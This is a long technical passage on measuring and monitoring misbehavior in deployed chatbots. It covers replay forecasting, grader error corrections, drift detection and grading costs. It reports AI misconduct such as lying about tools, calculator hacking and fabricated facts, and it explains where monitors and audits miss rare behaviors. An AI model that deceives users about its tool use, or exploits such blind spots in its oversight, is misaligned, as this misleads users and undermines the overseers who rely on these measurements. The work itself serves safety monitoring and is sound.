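"Fabricated facts" covers only cases where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

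The samples contained about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, with one graded reply from each. For rare behaviors, the variance of a rate per 100,000 is roughly the rate divided by the number of hundreds of thousands of turns in the sample. For hate, the standard error of the change is therefore:

√(17.8/2 + 39.0/7) = 3.8 per 100,000

The rise of 21.2 is 5.6 times its standard error. Testing 20 categories while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.0 standard errors. The changes in lying about tools, calculator hacking, emotional reliance, hate, fabricated facts and needless requests for confirmation all exceed this threshold, as does the fall in remarks about being tested, from 10.3 to 2.2.

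The fall in self-harm could easily be chance. It is based on about 10 flagged replies from GPT-5.2 and 26 from GPT-5.4, and a single test at the 5% level would have 80% power only if the rate had roughly doubled. Praise or help for extremism rose by a larger factor than anything in the table, from 0.8 to 4.6, but the 0.8 is based on only about two replies. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence when there are 20 categories.

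A change that exceeds sampling error can still come from something other than the model, such as the sampling period or the measuring procedure. The GPT-5.2 sample runs from December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter holidays, while the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in March, implies a rate of 59.5 for sexual content from GPT-5.2, but the June paper gives 88.7 for the same model. That gap is larger than the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. According to the system card, both the traffic and OpenAI's processing and evaluation software drift over time.

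### Variation while one model was in place

Williams and colleagues also calculated weekly rates for the first three models. The rate for the median category varied more within one deployment than between deployments. A company comparing the week before a release with the week after could therefore mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model.

Besides OpenAI's updates to system prompts, chance probably contributed to this variation. If the weekly rates come from the same samples, GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations amount to about 27,000 a week. A behavior with a steady rate of 20 per 100,000 would then produce about 5.4 flagged replies a week, with a standard deviation of 2.3. A week one standard deviation above average would show a rate 2.5 times as high as a week one standard deviation below, even if neither the model nor its users had changed. Rates for whole deployments are based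 on several times as many conversations, so chance inflates the differences between models less than it inflates the weekly variation. Chance also matters less for common behaviors, such as fabricated facts, which would produce about 72 flagged replies a week with a standard deviation of 12% of that number.

The study doesn't separate the variation due to traffic, system prompts and chance. The team drew past conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

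### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation holds the traffic fixed and changes only the model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. (The study could use only the eligible traffic described earlier.)
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described before, and add any to the list of categories.
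5. Freeze the grader's instructions, grade the replies and record the rates as forecasts.
6. If the company releases the model, grade its live replies in the same way and compare.

Each forecast depends on the model, the conversations and the software that runs the replay. Changing one of these at a time shows how much it matters:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both answer openings from GPT-5.2's traffic | The model |
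| GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own | The traffic |
| GPT-5.4 answers openings from its own traffic, compared with its live replies | The replay software and tools |

In the replays for this release, the rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, a factor of 1.8. The live rate rose by a factor of 2.2. The new model therefore seems to account for most of the rise. Changes in traffic, imperfect replay or chance would explain the remaining factor of about 1.25. This division is rough; if each replay covered 200,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the model's factor would run from about 1.1 to 2.8.

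Sexual content is harder to interpret, because the rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1 in the replays but rose from 88.7 to 110.2 in live traffic. Users may have started asking for different things, or the replays may have been unrealistic.

Unlike a holdback group, replay lets the company test the new model before any user sees it. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in each opening, and the user's messages responded to them, so a replay of one reply won't show whether a new model gradually draws users into more emotional conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the team's estimates.

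The openings also look like ordinary use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In six groups of conventional tests, it labeled at least 98.9% as tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study's most favorable result is that replay predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's usual method, which compares models on "Challenging Prompts", user requests that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods made predictions for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, or 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was correct in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven.

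Results on difficult prompts can be a misleading guide to live traffic, as they were for non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 to none, but in live traffic the rate went from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, a change well within sampling error.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always hundreds of times as common as others, though, so a forecast that only got their order right would also correlate well. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. An error of that size would hide a rise in flattery from 5% to 5.5%, which is a factor of only 1.1.

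For GPT-5.4, the team compared its forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that nothing will change. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, so the study found no overall gain (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determined the result:

| Category | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
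| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so a company relying on it would have believed it had nearly eliminated a behavior whose rate was about to triple.

Replay predicted live rates more accurately than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Part of its advantage in the first group is automatic, because assuming no change works worst for the categories that changed most. A company also cannot know before a release which categories those will be.

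Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to the replay software, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay had matched the live system perfectly. They have since fixed the mismatch.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, then improved the replay and registered a second set on April 20. GPT-5.4 was live by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results they would use to check the forecasts. They later found an error in the estimates based on Challenging Prompts. After they corrected it, replay led in six of nine categories instead of eight, with a p-value of 0.047. The paper says this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

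The forecasts OpenAI published at GPT-5.4's release did worse. The March system card covers 11 kinds of disallowed content, and only four moved in the direction it forecast, judging by the June paper's live rates. Some of the movements were too small to distinguish from chance, but the two clearest, in hate and emotional reliance, were not. The system card forecast that hate would fall from 27.1 to 20.1 per 100,000 and emotional reliance from 16.2 to 9.6, but both more than doubled in live traffic. The revised replay got the direction right for hate but still forecast 10.6 for emotional reliance, against a live rate of 32.1. That miss isn't among the 13 cases above because the category had no comparable set of Challenging Prompts.

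### Use in later releases

OpenAI kept using the method while changing it. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the forecasts experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases". The forecasts included a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false positives, possibly more for one model than the other.

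By July, OpenAI was comparing replays of the new and old models, rather than relying on a direct comparison between a forecast and the old model's live rate. Errors in the replay then affect both sides and partly cancel. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way, reports two statistically significant changes in disallowed content: a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad replies about mental health. Both results are tentative because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of categories.

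In the same system card, OpenAI measures the replay's error by having GPT-5.5 answer conversation openings from its own traffic and comparing the results with its live replies. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI considers the errors for disallowed content mostly consistent with chance, but several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be explained by chance.

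OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live rates because it had changed the replay too much in the meantime. In April, it forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and in July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July comparison found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop must come from how OpenAI measured it. Plotting the two forecasts as a trend would therefore overstate the improvement.

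Replay is most difficult when the model uses tools, because an unreleased model that edits files or sends requests on real systems could cause the harm the company is trying to predict. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses instead. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

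OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that this is mainly evidence about use inside the company, since outside users do different work.

### A threshold for unknown behaviors

The company can count only the behaviors it has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues therefore also used an automated audit to search GPT-5.4's live conversations for new kinds of misalignment. The audit found none, and they calculated how common a behavior could be without the audit detecting it.

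They assumed that the audit always finds a behavior that occurs at least 10 times in the sample of about 700,000 turns. To be found reliably, a behavior must have a true rate above 10 in 700,000, or 1.4 per 100,000, because a behavior with exactly that rate would by chance occur fewer than 10 times in almost half of all such samples.

The team wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold, and assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds of behavior to find. Dividing the 5% equally allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. The threshold is therefore the rate at which:

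P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

Counts of a rare behavior approximately follow a Poisson distribution, and a Poisson count with a mean of 20 falls below 10 about 0.5% of the time. The threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

A behavior just below this threshold could still occur almost 900,000 times a week, assuming, as before, that all of ChatGPT handles 31 billion turns a week.

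The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a behavior that occurs 10 times. If it recognized only half of the occurrences, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the release in which that behavior first appeared. As the team acknowledges, this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behavior. It is weak evidence that the audit would catch a subtler one, especially if the model's written reasoning shows no sign of it.

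### What outsiders can learn from WildChat

Independent auditors can replay public conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have them published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with the rates in ChatGPT traffic.

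Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. That is better than guessing but would often mislead someone checking a single release.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to live use, even though its conversations are older than the behavior. But in the six categories most tied to tool use and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have no more than two user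 messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

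The sample size limits what an auditor can detect even if the conversations are representative. Suppose hateful replies were as common in WildChat as in live traffic. In 100,000 replies from each model, an auditor would expect about 18 hateful ones from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. That difference is 2.8 standard errors, so a single test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had more than doubled.

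Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but a judge from another company would have been a better check for this bias.

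## Errors and changes in the grader, 2026

The misbehavior rates that OpenAI published for ChatGPT measure how often its graders flagged replies. A grader misses some bad replies and wrongly flags some good ones. It is usually a language model itself, so it can change without warning.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the probability that a grader flags a turn that shows the behavior. Specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a turn without the behavior. To estimate them, people label a sample of turns and compare their labels with the grader's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, checked GPT-5.4's labels this way on 164 pairs, each labeled as similar or not. The model correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of the 94 others, a specificity of 96.8%.

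The observed rate includes both correct and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Applying this formula before and after an update, with the same grader, and subtracting gives:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

With GPT-5.4's figures, the bracket is 0.84. A rise in flattery from 5% to 5.5% would be measured as a rise from 7.4% to 7.8%. The observed rates are too high because false flags outnumber missed cases, and the observed change is about a sixth too small.

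Solving the first formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, so the corrected rate is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%. More than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

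The correction can also give a negative rate, which is impossible, if the grader flags fewer turns than its false flags alone should produce. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for a commercial AI agent that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. The correction also does not make a regression easier to detect, because it divides the observed change and its standard error by the same number.

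### Why false flags matter more for rare behavior

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and a harmful behavior rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 turns, the observed rate rises from 109.0 to 113.5 per 100,000. Before the increase, the grader produces 9 correct flags and 100 false ones per 100,000 turns, or about eleven false flags for each correct one. Afterward, it produces 13.5 correct flags and still 100 false ones.

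A perfect grader would need about 784,000 graded turns per group to detect this change. Putting the observed rates into the same formula gives:

n per group = 7.84 × (0.001089 + 0.001134) / 0.00004495² = 8.6 million

The false flags are equally common before and after, so they don't bias the comparison. But their number varies by chance, and that variation hides the 4.5 additional correct flags. Perfect sensitivity would reduce the required number of turns only to 7.1 million, while a specificity of 99.99% would reduce it to 1.6 million.

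The same grader costs much less precision when the behavior is common:

| True change | Graded turns per group, perfect grader | Graded turns per group, this grader | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 | 35,600 | 1.1 times |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,050 | 5,270 | 1.3 times |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,300 | 164,000 | 2.1 times |
| 0.01% to 0.015% | 784,000 | 8.6 million | 11 times |

This explains why Kaplan found that the grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise. Unwanted answers to those questions ranged from about 3% to nearly 70%, depending on the model and its training. When Kaplan had 600 replies graded a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The 1.5% that changed hardly matter for a behavior that appears in 15% of replies, but they amount to 1,500 per 100,000, which is 150 times the baseline rate of the rare behavior above. Regrading also reveals only inconsistent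 errors, so if a grader wrongly flags the same reply both times, Kaplan's method doesn't count that as grader noise.

Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change, so the grader doesn't need to be more capable than the model it grades. This condition is hard to meet when the behavior is rare. If the new model writes in a warmer style that the grader sometimes mistakes for emotional manipulation, specificity might fall from 99.9% to 99.895%. That would add 5 false flags per 100,000, slightly more than the real regression adds, even though the grader itself hadn't changed.

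A practical remedy is to have people or a stronger grader check every flagged turn. Perfect checks would remove the false flags and reduce the number of turns the test needs per group from 8.6 million to about 870,000. Reviewers would read only about 970 flagged turns in each group. But they would not find bad turns that the grader had missed, and a new version might misbehave in a way the grader often misses.

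### Combining cheap labels with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference measures both kinds of error at once. It uses a large sample with only the grader's labels and a small random sample that also has trusted labels, usually from people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as:

estimate = grader's rate in the large sample − (grader's rate − trusted rate in the small sample)

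Suppose the grader flags 4.6% of a million turns for flattery. In a separate sample of 2,000 turns, it flags 92, or 4.6%, while people flag 100, or 5.0%. The grader's rate in the sample is 0.4 points too low, so adding 0.4 points to its rate for the million turns gives a corrected estimate of 5.0%.

If p is the grader's rate, n the size of the large sample and m the size of the small one, the variance is:

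variance = p(1 − p)/n + [share of turns mislabeled − (average error)²]/m

The second term is small when the grader is usually right. With a flattery rate of 5% and the grader assumed above, 2,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. Adding the grader's million labels reduces it to 0.17 points, about as precise as 16,000 human labels.

For the rare behavior, which occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, the grader mislabels about ten times as many turns as show the behavior. The method's plain formula therefore gives a standard error three times as large as using the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.08, and the grader's labels then reduce the number of human labels needed by only 7%. Drawing the human labels mainly from turns the grader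 flags, and weighting them as in stratified sampling, would help far more.

Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations. That comparison assumes the trusted labels come from the same traffic as the rest of the data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a company reuses old labels after the true rate has changed.

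Suppose a weaker grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. When 5% of turns are flattering, it flags 4.45%, so adding 0.55 percentage points gives the true rate. If flattery then doubles to 10%, the grader flags 7.9%. Adding the old 0.55 points gives 8.45%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.079 − 0.01)/0.69, or exactly 10%. Adding the same number before and after leaves the measured change at 3.45 points, although the true change is 5 points.

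The Rogan-Gladen result depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model's replies, so the safest approach is to collect fresh trusted labels for both versions. These labels are expensive, and adding a grader doesn't always reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven models could judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone.

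### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

A grader can change even when its version name doesn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers in June and August under the same version name. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, while a related component hadn't changed. The model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before all of them in August. A company using this model as a grader might have seen a change in one behavior and assumed that its own product had caused it.

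Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. A cheap grader scores every item from 0 to 1, and a stronger one scores a random sample, 30% of items in the main setup. The strong grader's scores serve as the trusted labels for prediction-powered inference. For each combination of topic and quality measure, a separate imaginary bettor, like those behind e-values, bets that quality has fallen. Six topics and five measures give 30 bettors, and raising an alert when any of them reaches $300 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%.

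Li then adds an anchor set of 200 old items whose human scores never change. After every fifth new item, the current strong grader scores one anchor, and a second group of bettors bets that the grader's average gap from the human scores has widened or narrowed. Only a change in the grader can affect this gap, because the anchors are old and a worse product doesn't alter them.

The two groups of bettors lead to one of three conclusions:

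- If neither group raises an alert, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor bettors raise an alert before the main bettors, or within a set number of items after them (the guard window), the grader has changed.
- If only the main bettors raise an alert, or the anchor bettors do so after the guard window, the product has changed.

The guard window is needed because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new items. The main bettors may notice the lower scores first and wrongly suggest that the product has gotten worse.

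Li tested the method on chatbot replies and on summaries, using streams of 1,200 items in which any change began at item 300. One test replaced the strong grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most measures. Another gave the original grader a stricter prompt. Each condition had 60 runs:

| What changed | Correct conclusion, chatbot replies | Correct conclusion, summaries |
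|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Product only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Grader replaced by a more lenient one | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Grader's prompt made stricter | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The figures for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300 items. With a window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of the 60 chatbot runs. The anchor bettors took a median of 370 items to detect the stricter prompt on chatbot replies and 498 to detect the more lenient grader. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, the method detected the lenient grader in only 4 of 60 runs.

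The result for lenient graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main bettors are designed to detect only falling scores and a lenient grader raises them. The stricter prompt lowers scores, so it better tests whether the method can correctly attribute a change to the grader or the model.

Li also applied an ordinary 5% test to the same anchor scores after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams, as expected when a test is repeated without correction. A method related to Page's cumulative sum chart, with a threshold Li set using 60 unchanged streams, is a fairer comparison. It raised false alarms on 8% of unchanged chatbot streams, compared with 3% for the anchor bettors, and detected the lenient grader in only 8% of runs.

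The whole system cost about 64% as much as using the strong grader on every item. It has three weaknesses for a company looking for small regressions. First, if the product and the grader change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the grader, so the company has to recheck the product after recalibrating. Second, because the anchors are old replies, they can't show that an unchanged grader is misjudging a new model's style. Third, 200 anchors are far too few for rare behavior, since the fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.895% would change an average of 0.01 labels across the whole set.

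A company could detect a change this small in the grader by regrading a million stored turns and comparing the old labels with the new ones. The change would add about 50 flags. The company would not need human labels, but the grader would have to be consistent enough for 50 new flags to stand out from the random variation in its labels.

### Learning what to look for

So far someone has always had to choose what to grade. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor work out what has changed as the data arrive. For each new item, the software does the following:

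1. Using only earlier items, estimate when a change most likely occurred.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish items after that date from items before it.
3. Score the new item with the classifier, and subtract the average score of 30 stored items from a normal period.
4. Update the running total: new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × difference).

The last step applies Shin and colleagues' rule for changes on an unknown date. The classifier can change its guess after every item without causing extra false alarms, because its guess is fixed before the next item arrives and it never trains on the stored items. If nothing has changed, a new item scores about as high as the stored items on average, whatever the classifier has learned.

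In one version, the classifier uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an item's meaning. In another, a language model extracts key phrases from each item, and software groups the phrases and finds the groups whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns these groups into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every item. Alerts from this version include a readable description of what may have changed.

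Zhou and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data:

| Data | Change | Fastest learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Language model's questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | Questions and embeddings combined |
| Doctors' edits to notes drafted by AI | An update to the drafting model, with details undisclosed | Embeddings, alone or combined with questions |

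On the reviews, the language model produced questions such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" It was only slightly slower to detect the change than a monitor given the true change in advance. A fixed monitor that compared each review with a written description of the change was much slower, so a correct description isn't enough if the monitor measures the change poorly.

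The closest test to a real deployment used medical notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, covering the 60 days before and after the update. The learned monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions also suggested what had improved. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%, and doctors separately reported that the new drafts contained less unneeded material.

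The guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, because 30 stored items can't show exactly what is normal. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 were enough for average gaps between false alarms of up to 10,000 items, far short of the 10 million turns in the control chart examples. They did not test the version that asks questions on unchanged streams, but argued that the guarantee still applies because the rest of the software is the same. That argument requires the language model to answer its questions consistently over time, so this monitor would need something like an anchor set too.

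Cost is another limit. A typical stream of 350 reviews cost $2.26 to monitor with the language model's questions, and a stream of 250 medical notes cost $13.59.

### Whether a monitor can find a behavior nobody has named

Zhou and colleagues' results show that a monitor can find and describe a change without being told what to look for, at least when the change is large. Someone who already knew to count mentions of ambiance would need about 21 reviews per group to detect the rise from 52% to 88%. Detecting the half-point rise in flattery would take roughly 1,500 times as many turns. If a behavior rises to 15 per 100,000, a stream of 300 replies would usually contain no examples of it for the language model to identify.

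A learned monitor that compares frequencies could still find habits that a search for misconduct would miss. Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 ChatGPT turns for new kinds of misaligned behavior, but a single mention of a goblin isn't misaligned, and only the rise in frequency makes it suspicious.

The monitor would also detect changes in what users ask, such as during a football tournament, because different questions lead to different replies. If the company kept a holdback group of users on the old version, it could reduce this problem by training the classifier to distinguish the two versions' replies from the same day. The company could also run the monitor on turns that users had complained about, where a rare fault would be more common, but this would miss faults that nobody reports.

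Once the monitor has suggested a question, the company can build a grader for it and estimate the behavior's rate. The estimate should use new turns, because the monitor picks the question whose answers changed most, and chance has probably exaggerated that change in the turns where the monitor found it.

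## What size of change can be detected, and how soon

A company that grades 100,000 turns a day can detect a half-point rise in flattery within a day. A 50% rise in a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 turns takes about two weeks to detect, and a 10% rise in the same behavior takes most of a year. These best-case times assume a perfect grader and only one behavior to watch. Under more realistic assumptions, each is about four times as long.

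### Graded turns and days

The figures in the table come from the standard sample-size formula, with a 5% significance level and 80% power. They assume that the company keeps a holdback group on the old version and splits each day's grading equally between that group and the new version.

| Change | Graded turns per group | Days at 10,000 graded turns a day | Days at 100,000 | Days at 1 million |
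|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 10 to 15 per 100,000 | 784,000 | 157 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 11 per 100,000 | 16.5 million | 3,300 | 330 | 33 |

The first and last rows both show a 10% rise, but detecting the one in the last row takes more than 500 times as many turns because the behavior is much rarer.

The same formula gives the smallest change that a fixed amount of grading can detect. By grading 1 million turns a day for a week, the company could detect a rise from 5% to 5.05%, or from 10 to about 12.2 per 100,000.

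The shortest time in the table, 0.06 days, is about an hour and a half. A sample collected that quickly would include only the people who happened to be online, so the company should spread the grading over at least a full day.

### What grading costs

The cost depends on how much text the grader reads and writes. Assume that it reads 2,000 tokens per turn, including its instructions and the conversation, and writes 200. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, so grading one turn costs $0.0003. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $2 and $10 for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol and $8 and $40 for the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. Grading both groups would then cost:

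| Change | Graded turns, both groups | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% to 5.5% | 62,400 | $19 | $370 | $1,500 |
| 10 to 15 per 100,000 | 1.57 million | $470 | $9,400 | $38,000 |
| 10 to 11 per 100,000 | 32.9 million | $9,900 | $198,000 | $790,000 |

Prices have fallen quickly. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Luna's predecessor cost $0.20 and $1.20. At those prices, the $470 test would cost about $1,000. OpenAI told Franzen that the new prices are permanent.

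Grading can usually wait, so sending requests in batches can reduce the cost further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a 50% discount for this. Companies that serve their own models would pay their own computing costs instead of these prices.

But a careful grader may write much more than 200 tokens. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, with a separate grader for each kind of misbehavior. If reasoning raised the output to 2,000 tokens, every cost in the table would be four times as high. Running 20 separate graders on each turn would multiply the cost by another 20.

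The cheapest model may also make too many mistakes. Suppose Luna has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, like the grader assumed in the previous section. Detecting the rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would then take 8.6 million turns per group and cost about $5,200. If the company used Astra to check every turn that Luna flagged, and Astra made no mistakes, 870,000 turns per group would be enough. Running Luna would cost about $520, and checking the roughly 1,940 flagged turns with Astra would add less than $50. Using Astra for every turn would cost about 65 times as much as using the two models together and would shorten the test by only a tenth.

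### Too few users

Grading m turns from each user multiplies the number of graded turns needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two turns from the same user. We again assume that r is 0.05. For a rare behavior, this means that if one turn is flagged, any other turn from the same user has about a 5% chance of being flagged too. With five turns per user, the company needs 1.2 times as many graded turns as it would with one turn per user.

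Grading more turns from the same people helps less and less. As m grows, the effective sample (the number of independent turns that would be equally informative) approaches the number of users divided by r and never exceeds it. A test that needs n independent turns per group therefore needs at least n × r users per group, however many turns it grades:

- 5% to 5.5%: about 1,560 users per group
- 10 to 15 per 100,000: about 39,200
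- 10 to 11 per 100,000: about 820,000

A 1% holdback group of ChatGPT users would contain 12 million people, enough to meet all three requirements. A company with 100,000 users, split evenly between versions, could not detect the smallest change at all. To detect the rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000, it would have to grade about 69 turns from each user, or 3.4 million turns per group instead of 784,000.

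The correlation is an assumption, and it strongly affects the number of turns needed. If it were 0.01, the same company would need only about 920,000 turns per group. A company can estimate the correlation from its own logs by grading several turns from each user in a sample.

### A thousand metrics instead of one

Most of the regressions of 2025 and 2026 were missed because nobody was monitoring the right metric, so it makes sense to monitor many. But each metric then needs a stricter alarm threshold. If a company runs 1,000 cumulative sum charts and wants only one false alarm per 10 million graded turns overall, each chart must average 10 billion turns between false alarms.

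In Lorden's formula, the detection delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average number of graded turns between false alarms. Raising that average from 10 million to 10 billion raises the logarithm from 16.1 to 23.0, so the delay grows by only 43%. For a rise in a behavior's rate from 1% to 1.2%, the delay goes from about 85,000 graded turns to 121,000.

That percentage is somewhat too low, because Lorden's formula overstates the delay for a single chart when the change is this small. The more precise approximation used earlier gives 34,000 turns for one chart and about 70,000 for each of 1,000 charts. Both calculations add about 36,000 turns, but in the second this doubles the delay. At 10,000 graded turns a day, the company would wait a week instead of three or four days, which is still a small increase for watching 999 more behaviors.

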